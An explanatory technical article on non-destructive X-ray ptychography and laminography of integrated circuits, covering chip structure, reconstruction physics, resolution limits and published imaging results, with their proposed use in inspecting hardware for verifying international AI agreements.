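# Non-destructive X-ray tomography and ptychography of integrated circuits

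## What is inside a chip and why an inspector would image it

An integrated circuit, or chip, is an electronic circuit built up in thin layers on a piece of silicon. Most of its transistors and wires are too small to see with a light microscope, and nearly all of them are buried under other layers. X-rays pass through those layers, so a computer can reconstruct the buried wiring in three dimensions from X-ray images taken at many angles, a technique called tomography. The sharpest reconstructions use ptychography, in which the computer calculates each image from the patterns that a narrow X-ray beam makes as it scatters in the chip. Neither technique requires grinding the circuit away.

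Engineers use images of a chip's interior to find manufacturing faults and to compare finished products with their designs. Proposals for international agreements on AI have added another use, which is to inspect the chips one state would rely on to check that another keeps its promises. The other state might have made or handled these verification chips. Whether inspectors could image all of them or only a few depends first on the size and number of the parts inside.

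### From package to transistor

Most of a chip, as sold, is packaging. The circuit sits on the die, a rectangle of silicon often about a centimetre across. The package protects the die and connects its tiny, closely spaced contacts to solder balls spaced widely enough to attach to a circuit board. A package may contain several dies. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. They found a processor die of about 140 square millimetres and, above it, a second package containing two stacks of four memory dies each, with a layer of plastic-based wiring between the two packages. An inspector who wants to examine the processor has to get past the packaging and the memory first.

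Most of the die is the substrate, a piece of crystalline silicon that supports the rest. The transistors occupy a very thin layer at its surface. A transistor is a switch in which a strip of conductor, called the gate, controls whether current flows through the silicon beside it. In many recent chips, that silicon is shaped into upright fins, and the gate lies across them. Each transistor in the Kirin's logic has two fins, and the fins repeat every 30 to 32 nm. Designers combine transistors into standard cells, which are ready-made blocks that they tile in rows. STEEL Team and colleagues put the density of the process at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, so a die of this size filled with logic would hold about 16 billion transistors.

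The interconnect sits above the transistors. It consists of layers of metal wiring, mostly copper, with a glassy insulator such as silicon dioxide between the wires and vertical connections called vias between the layers. Modern processors have more than 15 of these layers, according to *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022), an account of X-ray chip imaging at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The Kirin has 14. The finest wires are at the bottom, where they join the terminals inside a single cell. Higher layers carry signals between cells and then between whole blocks of the circuit, and the contact pads at the top connect the die to its package. In the Kirin, the distance from one wire to the next grows about 140-fold, from 32.5 nm in the lowest layer to 4,600 nm in the highest.

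Some of the newest chips are arranged differently. Intel's 18A process delivers power through the back of the wafer (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*), so the transistors lie between two sets of wiring.

### Node names and real pitches

Manufacturers name each generation of their technology after a length, such as "7 nm". This name, called the process node, once corresponded to the length of a transistor's gate, but since about 2011 the names have diverged from any length on the chip. To know how sharp an image must be, an inspector instead needs the pitch, which is the distance from one wire or gate to the next identical one.

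SKY130, an older process from the American manufacturer SkyWater, is a convenient reference because its design rules are public. SkyWater describes it as a hybrid of 180 nm and 130 nm technology, with one layer of local interconnect and five layers of metal. Under SkyWater's *Periphery Rules*, a wire in the first metal layer must be at least 140 nm wide and at least 140 nm from its neighbour, which gives a minimum pitch of 280 nm. The table lists such minimums beside the pitches that STEEL Team and colleagues measured on the Kirin. The Kirin's process, N+3, is SMIC's third in the "7 nm" class.

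| Structure | SKY130 ("130 nm") | SMIC N+3 ("7 nm" class) |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | 360 nm | 57 nm |
| Lowest wiring layer | 340 nm | 32.5 nm |
| Metal 1 | 280 nm | 38 nm |
| Metal 2 | 280 nm | 40 nm |
| Metal 3 | 600 nm | 44 nm |
| Metal 4 | 600 nm | 80–82 nm |

The two gate figures are not quite comparable. The SKY130 rule applies to gate lines with no contact between them, and adding a contact requires wider spacing. The 57 nm figure already includes room for contacts.

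Pitch understates the difficulty, because an inspector also has to see whether neighbouring wires touch. The narrow wires in the Kirin's lowest layer are 21.5 to 24 nm wide, which leaves about 10 nm of insulator between them. The gap in SKY130's first metal layer is 140 nm. Showing the Kirin's gap as clearly would require an image about 14 times finer in each direction, with about 2,700 times as many voxels (the cells of a three-dimensional image) for the same volume.

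A single pitch can be as misleading as a node name. SMIC's N+3 process has a tighter pitch (32.5 nm) than Intel's Panther Lake processors (36 nm), which are made on 18A, a process two or three generations newer by name. Yet N+3 fits 38% fewer transistors per square millimetre than the densest version of 18A. Tom's Hardware attributes part of this to Intel's rear power wiring, which leaves more room for signal wires at the front, so Intel can space them more loosely. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* points out that TSMC, Intel and Samsung also follow no common standard for gate pitch, metal pitch or cell height, so "2 nm" can stand for three different sets of dimensions. The industry's 2021 roadmap projected a gate pitch of 45 nm and a minimum metal pitch of 20 nm for "2 nm" chips.

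### Inspection by removing layers

Laboratories usually examine such structures with an electron microscope. It easily resolves a 10 nm gap, but its electrons scatter close to the surface, so it can sharply image only what the operator has exposed. The laboratory therefore photographs one layer, grinds or etches it off, and photographs the next, which destroys the chip. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) describes the same cycle of analysing and removing one thin slice at a time.

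A quicker alternative is to cut the die and look at the exposed face, as STEEL Team and colleagues did. Most of their close-up views are between 0.3 and 0.6 micrometres wide, on a die more than ten thousand times wider. Views this small can characterise a manufacturing process but cover far too little to check a circuit. One cut aimed at the graphics processor's logic landed in a neighbouring block of memory, which they realised only after a chemical analysis.

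The semiconductor industry has long used full delayering of whole circuits in failure analysis and patent disputes. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose applying it to a random sample of the chips that a verification scheme depends on. They expect some to object that this would be too slow, but argue that the work can run in parallel. For a chip with N layers, a laboratory could take N copies, grind each down to a different layer and scan them all at once. Scanning more copies of each layer would help remove noise from the images.

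Taking each layer from a different chip saves time but destroys more chips. The assembled picture then describes a real chip only if all the copies are identical, and in a dispute between rival states, that is part of what the inspector has to establish.

### Absorption and phase contrast

An X-ray photon suitable for this work has an energy of several thousand electronvolts (keV), a few thousand times that of a photon of visible light. Atoms absorb such photons mainly through their innermost electrons. Light elements such as silicon and oxygen do so weakly and heavier ones such as copper much more strongly. If *I*₀ is the intensity that enters a material, the intensity left after a thickness *t* is

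*I* = *I*₀ exp(−*μt*),

where *μ* is a constant for that material at that photon energy. Levi and Aeppli give a penetration depth of around 30 micrometres for the X-rays they used, which means that about 37% of the photons survive each 30 micrometres. The wiring of a chip is thinner than that, so plenty of photons cross it from top to bottom. Practically none would cross a die 10 mm wide from edge to edge.

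Absorption contrast is the difference in *μ* between two materials, and it produces the familiar X-ray shadow picture. It depends strongly on photon energy. Copper's absorption jumps just above a threshold near 9 keV, where photons have enough energy to knock out its innermost electrons. In *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits*, Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2022) used this jump by generating X-rays in a thin film of platinum, which emits strongly at 9.4 keV. They resolved 160 nm features in six layers of a "130 nm" chip with copper wires in silicon dioxide. They estimate that imaging speed is proportional to the rate of useful photons and to the square of the contrast, so halving the contrast quadruples the exposure needed.

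Thin wires suffer most from this. An X-ray wave also changes in a second way as it passes through matter, however, because its crests shift slightly relative to those of a wave that took another path. Physicists describe both effects with a single refractive index,

*n* = 1 − *δ* + *iβ*.

At wavelength *λ*, the constant *β* determines absorption (*μ* = 4π*β*/*λ*), and *δ* determines the phase shift, which is 2π*δt*/*λ* radians for a material of thickness *t*. At about 6 keV, a copper wire 100 nm thick absorbs roughly 1% of the photons, which reduces the wave's amplitude by about 0.5%. The same wire shifts the phase by about 0.1 radian relative to an equal thickness of silicon dioxide, so its effect on the wave's phase is about twenty times larger than its effect on the amplitude. An image formed from these phase shifts has phase contrast.

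A detector counts photons but does not record phase. Phase can be recovered from interference, which Levi and Aeppli explain using a slit with two small objects inside it. X-rays passing through the slit form one pattern of bright and dark bands, X-rays scattered by the objects form another, and the two combine on the detector. If the objects move within the slit, the relative phase of the two patterns changes, and so does the combined pattern. A computer can work out where the objects are from the combined pattern. The method needs coherent X-rays, whose waves keep in step across the beam.

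### The verification problem

Baker and colleagues consider a state, the Prover, that must show a Verifier that it is following rules on large-scale AI. They assume the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the data-centre operator and the user may all collude on their government's orders. Hardware checks matter most when the Prover operates chips from suppliers the Verifier does not trust. A Verifier that runs its own hardware has easier options, such as buying from suppliers it trusts or repeating a computation on chips from several makers.

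One proposed verification chip is the guarantee processor in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). It would sit beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, collect data on the chip's work and check that work against the agreed rules. The Verifier has reason to fear false reports, and the Prover has reason to fear a hidden switch that could disable its computers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, but rejects the same exchange for the guarantee processor, because one bloc could plant a flaw that restricts the other's chips. It suggests that rivals could design components together from scratch. Even then, they would not know from the design alone whether the factory had built the chip correctly.

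Inspectors could test that on a few randomly selected chips, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes. Delayering would destroy the chips they test and leave the ones in service unexamined, and a cheat needs to alter only some of those. If one chip in a thousand has been altered, a random sample of ten has a 1% chance of including it. Chips can also be substituted after they leave the factory. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, summarised in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), lists swapping the die inside a package among the attacks that no later update can repair, and finds no single check sufficient against a highly capable adversary. *Fingerprinting* proposes an arrangement of devices that does not require both sides to trust the same processor. If that works, inspecting chips matters less,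 although components that both sides trust would still add a layer of defence.

Where a scheme does depend on a particular chip, the inspector has to show that the chip about to go into service matches an agreed design. Baker and colleagues divide this task into checking that the shapes on the die match the claimed layout and checking that the layout corresponds to the claimed netlist (the list of components and their connections) with nothing added. Engineers have to examine the design files separately to establish that the agreed design itself contains no backdoor. In an early test of the first kind of comparison, Levi and Aeppli put a small flaw into the design file for the wiring layer nearest the silicon and compared the file with their X-ray image of a "16 nm" chip. They found the discrepancy immediately obvious, but unlike a real inspector, they already knew it was there.

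It is less clear how much of the die the image must cover. Baker and colleagues suggest that scanning only certain components, such as a known security module, would save time. Nakamura and colleagues object to choosing a region in advance because the location of a compromised feature is often unknown. Baker and colleagues point out elsewhere that the Verifier has to confirm that a security module is wired into the rest of the chip and is not a decoy, which supports the wider scan.

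The states that commission a verification chip can make inspection easier by choosing a manufacturing process with coarser wires. A guarantee processor has to be fast enough for its checks, but it does not need the finest wires available. If an older process such as SKY130 were fast enough, inspectors would be looking for gaps of 140 nm between wires instead of 10 nm.

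## How X-ray ptychography and tomography produce a three-dimensional image

Existing X-ray lenses are too coarse to image structures as small as a 10 nm gap, as physicist Mirko Holler explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Ptychography avoids this problem because its beam can be much wider than the details of interest. Each image is flat, with all the layers of the chip overlapping, so the instrument has to repeat the process at hundreds or thousands of angles to separate them.

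### Recording the diffraction patterns

The X-rays usually come from a synchrotron, a large ring in which circulating electrons give off very bright beams. Ptychography can use only the coherent part of the beam. *LamNI* (Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues, 2020) describes an instrument at the Swiss Light Source, the Paul Scherrer Institute's synchrotron. The instrument focuses the beam with a Fresnel zone plate, a disc of fine concentric rings that bend the X-rays.

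Operators often place the sample slightly beyond the focus, where the spot is wider and they can scan in larger steps. *BeST* (2026) describes an experiment at the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg in which lenses focused the beam to a spot of about 95 by 136 nm. The chip, a "40 nm" microcontroller, was 1.5 mm beyond the focus, where the spot was about 800 nm across. The reconstruction had voxels of 8.8 nm, roughly 90 times narrower than the spot on the chip.

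A detector behind the sample, often several metres away, records the spread of the X-rays as a diffraction pattern, which looks nothing like the chip. A set of wires that repeats every *p* nanometres scatters X-rays of wavelength *λ* at an angle of about *λ*/*p* radians, so information about finer structures lands nearer the detector's edges. This sorting by fineness is a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into repeating patterns of different spacing and direction.

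After each exposure, the stage moves the sample by less than the width of the spot, so that neighbouring exposures overlap. As a rule of thumb, Guizar-Sicairos and Thibault (2021) write in *Ptychography*, the beam should cover every part of the sample at least twice. The steps can still be far larger than the details in the final image. A typical step in LamNI is 1.5 micrometres, more than 100 times the width of its 13 nm voxels.

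The mathematics is short. Let *P* describe the beam where it meets the sample and *O* describe how the sample changes the beam's strength and phase at each point. With the beam at position *s*, the wave that leaves the sample is

*ψ*(*x*) = *P*(*x* − *s*) · *O*(*x*),

and the detector records the intensity

*I* = |F[*ψ*]|²,

where F is the Fourier transform. The aim is to find *O*.

### Recovering the lost phase

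The detector records the wave's intensity, which is the square of its magnitude, but not its phase. Without the phase, a computer can't reverse the Fourier transform in one step to recover the wave leaving the sample. The phase includes basic information such as where things are. For example, if the wave leaving the sample shifts sideways, only the phase at the detector changes, and the recorded pattern stays the same.

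Overlap supplies what a single pattern lacks. Every part of the chip contributes to at least two patterns, each time lit by a different part of the beam, and the computer looks for one object and one beam that account for all the patterns at once. Miao (2025), in *Computational microscopy with coherent diffractive imaging and ptychography*, sets out the usual procedure:

1. Start with a guess for the beam *P* and the object *O*.
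2. Multiply them at one scan position to get the wave leaving the sample.
3. Apply the Fourier transform to predict the wave at the detector, including its phase.
4. Keep the predicted phase, but replace the predicted magnitude with the square root of the measured intensity.
5. Reverse the Fourier transform to get a corrected wave at the sample.
6. Adjust *P* and *O* to fit the corrected wave better, then move to the next scan position.

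Early guesses at the phase are mostly wrong. A wrong phase at one position puts errors into the reconstructed object, and these errors distort the prediction for the next, overlapping position. The computer keeps correcting until the predictions match the measurements at every position, which takes tens or hundreds of passes through the data. The first guess can be rough, although Guizar-Sicairos and Thibault note that the computer needs the beam's approximate diameter and curvature unless the scan uses fine steps and plenty of photons. The beam also needs some internal structure, because moving the sample through a perfectly uniform beam would not change the recorded intensities in a useful way.

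Miao divides the number of independent measurements by the number of unknowns. Without noise, a unique solution becomes possible when this ratio reaches one, but real data require a ratio several times higher. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (Kang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used data from a "16 nm" chip scanned with LamNI. At each angle, the instrument recorded about 200 patterns of 512 by 512 pixels, or 52 million intensities. The image at that angle has about 1.4 million pixels, each with an unknown magnitude and phase, and the beam adds about half a million more unknowns. This gives roughly 16 measurements per unknown, but the effective ratio is lower because many pixels near the edge of the detector record very few photons.

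The reconstruction assumes that the beam's position on the sample is known. LamNI uses laser interferometers to measure the sample's position relative to the zone plate, and this relative position stays steady to within about 1.1 nm during an exposure. Holler and colleagues used software to refine the positions in a scan of a chip and found errors of about 4 nm in each direction. Ptychographic data contain enough redundancy for software to correct small errors like these.

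### Pixel size

Since fine details scatter to wide angles, the size of the detector limits the detail in the image. A detector of width *W* at a distance *z* catches X-rays up to an angle of *W*/2*z* on either side of the centre. The finest repeating pattern it can record therefore has a period of 2*λz*/*W*. An image needs two pixels to show one period, a light one and a dark one, so the pixel size is

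Δ = *λz*/*W*.

Take X-rays with a wavelength of 0.21 nm (a photon energy of about 5.9 keV), a detector 7 m away and a target pixel of 13 nm. The detector has to be

*W* = *λz*/Δ = 0.21 nm × 7 m / 13 nm ≈ 0.113 m

wide, or about 1,500 pixels of 75 micrometres each. The X-rays that reach its edge have turned by less than half a degree. The same formula reproduces the figures for the chip in Kang and colleagues' paper. There the photon energy was 6.2 keV (0.20 nm), the detector was 5.23 m away and the computer used a square of it 38.4 mm wide, which gives the reported pixel size of 27.2 nm.

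To reach 4 nm pixels with the 0.113 m detector, an operator could move it to within about 2.2 m of the sample. Moving it closer also narrows the fine fringes that interference between opposite sides of the beam produces on the detector. For two detector pixels to fit across each fringe, the beam at the sample can be at most *λz*/2*p* wide, where *p* is now the width of a detector pixel. This limit falls from about 10 micrometres at 7 m to 3 micrometres at 2.2 m, so the scan would need more positions to cover the same area. Guizar-Sicairos and Thibault point out that this limit is not rigid, since finer scan steps can make up for a coarse detector.

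The number of scattered photons falls steeply with angle. If too few reach the edge of the detector, the outer part of the pattern is mostly noise, and the image's resolution is coarser than its 13 nm pixel size.

### From projections to a volume

At each point in a flat image, the phase is the sum of the phase shifts from all the materials along the X-ray's path. Such an image is called a projection. A via in the lowest layer and a wire in the highest can appear at the same place in a projection, and the image doesn't show which is above the other.

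Before combining the projections, the software has to remove the arbitrary constant phase, slope and sideways shift that ptychography leaves in each one. Phase also repeats every 2π radians, so a thick piece of metal can look like a thin one until the software adds the right number of whole cycles. In LamNI, turning the sample to a new angle can shift it by about 1 micrometre relative to the mirrors used to track its position, so the software aligns the projections by comparing them with one another.

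Tomography works because the Fourier transform of a projection is a flat slice through the centre of the object's three-dimensional Fourier transform, at right angles to the beam. Turning the sample turns the slice, and enough slices fill the whole space. The slices crowd together near the centre, where the coarse detail lies, and spread apart further out. To correct for this, the standard method, filtered back-projection, first strengthens the fine detail in each projection. It then spreads each projection back through the volume along the beam and adds up the results.

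That spreading determines how many angles the scan needs. The finest detail lies furthest from the centre, where the gaps between slices are widest, and a wider object has a more finely structured Fourier transform, which leaves less room for gaps. Du, Di and colleagues (2021), in *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens*, give the condition, called the Crowther criterion, as

*N*_θ = (π/2) × *D*/Δ,

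where *D* is the width of the object and Δ is the voxel size. *Optimising the tilt increment for in situ cryo-electron tomography* writes the same rule as *d* = π*D*/*n*, with *n* for the number of angles and a resolution *d* that corresponds to two voxels.

A pillar 10 micrometres wide with 13 nm voxels needs about 1,200 angles. Halving the voxel size or doubling the width doubles that number. A whole die 10 mm wide would need 1.2 million angles, even if X-rays could cross it edge-on.

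Every projection contributes to every voxel, so the photons needed for one good flat image can be spread over all the angles, and the total exposure does not grow in proportion to their number. Du and colleagues cite a 1976 result that a three-dimensional reconstruction needs the same total dose as a flat image of equal resolution and statistical quality, provided that the software can align the noisy individual projections. Adding angles still takes more time, because each one requires turning the stage and running another complete ptychographic scan.

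### Laminography and the missing cone

Tomography suits a narrow pillar, which has a similar thickness from every side. A die is a flat plate, so when one of thickness *t* turns by an angle *α* away from facing the beam, the X-rays cross *t*/cos *α* of material. This is almost six times *t* at 80° and rises without limit towards 90°. Near 90°, the plate may also hit the equipment. If the scan stops before 90°, a wedge-shaped part of the die's Fourier transform is not measured. Cutting a pillar out of the chip allows a complete scan of the pillar but destroys the chip.

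Laminography instead tilts the axis of rotation, which is at 61° to the beam in LamNI, compared with 90° in tomography. The die lies flat on the stage and turns in its own plane, like a record on a sloping turntable. The X-rays cross about 2.1 times its thickness throughout the scan, so every projection has similar quality. Unlike in tomography, projections from opposite sides are not mirror images, so the die has to make a full turn. The number of angles needed depends on the die's thickness rather than its width. Holler and colleagues built LamNI to reach any part of a 12 by 12 mm area, large enough for many whole dies.

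Each projection fills a plane in Fourier space at right angles to the beam. *Synchrotron radiation computed laminography for polymer composite failure studies* explains that turning these planes about a tilted axis still leaves two cones without data, one above the centre and one below. At 61°, the sides of each cone lie 29° from the axis, and the cones together cover about 13% of all directions. A tomography scan that turned the die by 61° to either side would miss a wedge covering about 32% of all directions.

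The empty cones point straight up and down through the chip, so the missing information is mainly about depth. A continuous, uniform sheet of metal would add the same amount to every projection and would be almost invisible. The edges of a wire remain clear from above, but its top and bottom faces blur. The loss also depends on how finely the pattern varies across the chip. For a pattern that repeats every 100 nm across the chip, a 61° scan captures vertical variation with periods down to about 55 nm. For one that repeats every 1,000 nm, the limit is about 550 nm.

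*Laminography as a tool for imaging large-size samples with high resolution* shows the effect on a simulated integrated circuit, reconstructed at tilts from 0° (ordinary tomography) to 50°. Bright metal layers left tails in areas that should have been uniform, most visibly at 40° and 50°. The paper recommends tilts of 30° or less, and LamNI's geometry corresponds to 29° on this scale.

Software can fill the cones using assumptions about what a chip looks like, and learned reconstruction relies more heavily on such assumptions. The filled-in part of the image comes from those assumptions, however plausible it looks. Kang and colleagues found that their most densely sampled reconstruction, with 2,000 angles and its cones filled in afterwards, was still ambiguous in depth. When they used it as the reference for counting errors in other reconstructions, they had to leave out the layers it did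 not show clearly. An inspector would often need this kind of detail to check whether a via joins two layers.

### Thick samples

The projections described so far assume that X-rays travel through the chip in straight lines. This is only approximately true, because X-rays begin to spread when they meet a small structure. A detail of size *δ*ᵣ spreads the wave by an angle of about *λ*/*δ*ᵣ, so after a distance *T* the blur is about *Tλ*/*δ*ᵣ wide. For the blur to stay smaller than the detail, *T* has to be less than about *δ*ᵣ²/*λ*. The detail size is squared because finer details both spread the wave more and are obscured by less blur.

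Li and Maiden (2018), in *Multi-slice ptychographic tomography*, give the limit as

*T* ≤ 5.2 *δ*ᵣ²/*λ*,

with a coefficient that comes from numerical calculations. Du, Nashed and colleagues (2019), in *Three dimensions, two microscopes, one code*, start from the optics of lenses and arrive at 5.4. This distance is the depth of field. For a resolution of 4 nm and a wavelength of 0.21 nm, it is

5.2 × (4 nm)² / 0.21 nm ≈ 400 nm.

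The wiring of a modern chip is several micrometres thick. Tsai, Usov and colleagues (2016) write in *X-ray ptychography with extended depth of field* that the limited depth of field forces a compromise between resolution and sample thickness. This compromise is a problem mainly for the newest chips. For SKY130, a resolution of 70 nm would be enough to show the 140 nm gaps in the first metal layer, and the depth of field at that resolution is about 120 micrometres, far more than the thickness of the wiring.

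One remedy is the multi-slice method, in which software divides the sample into slices. It multiplies the wave by the first slice, calculates how the wave spreads on its way to the second, multiplies again, and continues to the last slice. Li and Maiden tested this with visible light on a glass tube 90 micrometres wide and full of glass beads, using a setup with a depth of field of about 27 micrometres. When they treated the tube as a single layer, the densely packed areas were badly distorted. With five slices, they could see the inside of a hollow bead.

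Multi-slice methods also recover a little depth information from a single angle. The formula in *Resolving 500 nm axial separation by multi-slice X-ray ptychography* implies that the 13 nm geometry worked out above would separate layers only if they were at least about 4 micrometres apart. Even so, this information reduces the number of angles needed. Du, Di and colleagues calculate that once a reconstruction uses it fully, that number no longer grows with the width of the sample.

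In 2024, the Paul Scherrer Institute group imaged a pillar just under 5 micrometres wide, about twelve times the depth of field at the group's record resolution of 4 nm. To handle this thickness, it used filtered back-propagation, a method from visible-light microscopy. Ordinary back-projection copies the same flat image to every depth, whereas back-propagation calculates how the recovered wave would have looked at each depth, much like refocusing a camera, before adding up the results from all the angles.

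In Fourier space, each view fills part of a sphere of radius 1/*λ*, called the Ewald sphere. Ordinary tomography approximates this part as a flat slice. The two almost coincide near the centre, but for a pattern that repeats *q* times per unit of length, they are about *λq*²/2 apart, so the approximation fails first for the finest details. Back-propagation corrects this error by placing the data on the sphere.

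The underlying theory assumes that each X-ray scatters only once, which is doubtful in an object full of metal. Nevertheless, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, report that back-propagation extended the depth of field at least tenfold without multi-slice calculations, even for integrated circuits. At 4 nm resolution, a tenfold extension gives a depth of field of about 4 micrometres. The circuit that Kang and colleagues reconstructed was 3.9 micrometres thick, but at LamNI's tilt X-rays would cross 8 micrometres of it. Scanning such a chip flat at 4 nm would therefore require about a twentyfold extension.

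### A wobbling beam

The second advance dealt with beam movement. In 2017 the group imaged a chip at 15 nm, and over the next several years better equipment and software improved the resolution by only 1 or 2 nm. The researchers then noticed that shorter exposures produced sharper diffraction patterns. This was the first clue that the beam was wobbling and that each long exposure had been averaging over the movement. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, in *High-resolution resolution X-ray tomography via burst ptychography*, measured instabilities of 20 nm, five times the resolution they were aiming for.

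Burst ptychography takes many exposures of a few milliseconds each at every scan position, while keeping the total number of photons the same. Each exposure catches too few photons to use alone, so the software works out where the beam was during each one and adds together only those with the beam in the same place. This gives each group a sharp pattern with enough photons to use, and a more accurate beam position for the reconstruction.

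The usual alternative, mixed-state ptychography, takes one long exposure and estimates from the blurred pattern how the beam moved. Aidukas and colleagues compared the two methods directly on a chip and got a markedly better image from the burst method, which they attributed to the corrected positions. However, the burst method produces much more data, and its individual frames are so noisy that the beam's position is difficult to find, especially if the wobble changes from one scan position to the next. According to Physics Today, the same approach could help laboratories with microscopes less stable than LamNI by compensating for the instability.

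### Measuring resolution

Researchers need a way to measure resolution that does not depend on someone judging whether an image looks sharp. The most common one is Fourier shell correlation, which tests how well a result repeats. They divide the data in two, for example by taking alternate angles, and reconstruct a separate volume from each half. They then take the Fourier transforms of both volumes and compare them one spatial frequency at a time. All the values for one frequency *q* lie on a spherical shell, and the correlation on that shell is

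FSC(*q*) = Re Σ *F*₁*F*₂* / √(Σ|*F*₁|² · Σ|*F*₂|²),

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the values in the two transforms, the raised asterisk marks the complex conjugate and the sums run over the shell. For coarse structures the halves agree and the result is close to 1. For very fine ones each half contains mostly its own noise, and the result drops towards 0.

The resolution corresponds to the frequency at which the curve falls below a chosen threshold. The half-bit threshold is a common choice and is about 0.17 on a shell with many values. At that point the signal in the full data is about 0.41 times as strong as the noise, which gives half a bit of information per voxel (log₂ 1.41 ≈ 0.5). *Coherent imaging at the diffraction limit* used this threshold to report a resolution of 22 nm for a piece of coated porous glass. The one-bit threshold, about 0.33, is stricter and gives a coarser resolution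 for the same data.

Published resolution figures also differ in whether they give a full period of the finest resolved pattern or half of one. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026) reports 77 nm for a chip scanned with a laboratory instrument, and defines this as the inverse of the threshold frequency, which is a full period. A second measure in the paper, based on the contrast between wiring and background, gives 82 nm. Holler and colleagues report 18.9 nm for a "16 nm" chip with 13 nm voxels. This must be half a period, because the finest pattern such voxels can show repeats every 26 nm. The finest pattern they resolved therefore repeats about every 38 nm. As a half period, the laboratory figure would also be about 38 nm, which is twice the synchrotron figure rather than four times.

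The two halves can agree and both be wrong, because any error they share raises the correlation. For instance, both halves of a laminography scan lack the same cone of data. If the software fills it with the same assumptions, the two volumes will show the same structures there, even though nobody measured them. The correlation is also an average over the whole volume, which had almost 9 billion voxels in Holler and colleagues' scan of the "16 nm" chip, so it is little help in judging whether one particular via is sharp.

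## Resolution achieved on real chips

The sharpest X-ray images of chips show narrow pillars that researchers had cut out of a chip. Images of flat, uncut regions are several times coarser, but only these are directly relevant to inspecting chips that will be used afterwards. Articles often quote a single resolution, such as 4 nm, without explaining what the instrument scanned.

### Pillars cut out of chips

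The Paul Scherrer Institute group published three-dimensional images of two chips in 2017. One was a commercial "22 nm" processor, the Intel Pentium G3260, and the other was a "110 nm" chip from a silicon detector, which the institute had designed. The researchers used an ion beam to mill a cylinder about 10 micrometres wide from each chip, so that X-rays could reach the sample from every side. *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits* reports a best resolution of 14.6 nm in all directions. Robinson (2017), in *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution*, attributes this figure to the Intel chip and gives 35 nm for the detector chip.

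The institute had the detector chip's design to compare with the image, and Robinson reports a perfect match. This is good evidence that the method doesn't add or omit structures at 35 nm, although the test covered only one small cylinder from a chip made with an old, coarse process. The image also gave the density of every voxel, which the researchers could combine with their knowledge of the chip's materials to work out which element each voxel contained.

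The image of the detector chip also showed vias, part of a capacitor and individual transistors, according to a review in the trade magazine *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*. The transistors' gate contacts varied in thickness and seemed not to connect fully. However, the researchers rendered only the voxels above a chosen threshold, so a contact much thinner than 35 nm could look broken even if it conducts.

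The researchers had no design for the Intel chip. After the X-ray scans, they cut both samples into thin slices with an ion beam and photographed the slices with an electron microscope. Robinson reports that the two sets of images agreed well, though the electron images were of lower quality. The X-ray images of the Intel chip show individual wires running through the layers down to the transistors. The narrowest wires are about 45 nm wide and the transistors are 34 nm high, according to *X-Rays Create 3D Images Of A Microchip's Interior* (Enriquez, 2017).

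Levi and Aeppli also point to imperfect joints between the layers and roughness where the copper meets its insulator. When the team scanned similar cylinders from other companies' chips, it found that such details were distinctive, like fingerprints, and showed a good deal about how each chip was made. An inspector without a chip's layout file might therefore still be able to test a claim about which factory made it.

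The pillar that the group imaged at 4 nm in 2024 came from an AMD processor, according to Flaherty's *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record*. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* identifies it as a Ryzen made with TSMC's "7 nm" process. The images show the features and positions of individual transistors and the wiring. The scan was ordinary tomography, although Tom's Hardware calls it laminography, which would suggest a flat chip. A photograph from the Paul Scherrer Institute shows the pillar standing on a pin. Advanced chips have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, according to the institute. At 100 million, a pillar 5 micrometres wide holds about 2,000 of them.

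No published X-ray image of a chip seems to have beaten 4 nm since then. Aidukas and colleagues still gave that figure in 2025, and Holler cites it in the summary of *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS*, a talk he gave after the Swiss Light Source's recent upgrade. The beamline now has new optics designed for coherent X-rays and a fast shutter to handle the extra power, but the group does not appear to have published a chip image from it yet. Levi and Aeppli expect that the technique can, in principle, image structures smaller than 2 nm.

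### Flat chips

The X-ray scan in these experiments is non-destructive but the milling before it is not, although the group's published work often describes the experiments as non-destructive. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* acknowledges that the milling is destructive. It adds that researchers have to choose a pillar's location before the scan, and that cutting the pillar out separates the circuit from its surroundings.

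Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2019), in *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom*, avoided the milling by using laminography. They mounted a whole "16 nm" logic chip, 2.5 by 2.5 mm, after polishing its substrate down to 20 micrometres. An overview scan covered 300 by 300 micrometres at a resolution of 500 nm. They then picked a region 40 micrometres across from the overview and scanned it at 18.9 nm in the same instrument, without preparing the chip again. The second image shows every layer and its wiring. An inspector could use the same method to zoom in on anything odd in an overview, which is impossible with a pillar.

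The finely scanned volume was 15 times larger than the group's earlier pillar scans. According to the review in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*, its size was limited only by the two days of measuring time available. The flat scan used 2,872 angles and about 1.4 million diffraction patterns, compared with 914 angles and 300,000 patterns for a 10-micrometre pillar. For comparison, the researchers ground another copy of the chip down to its second-lowest layer and imaged it with an electron microscope.

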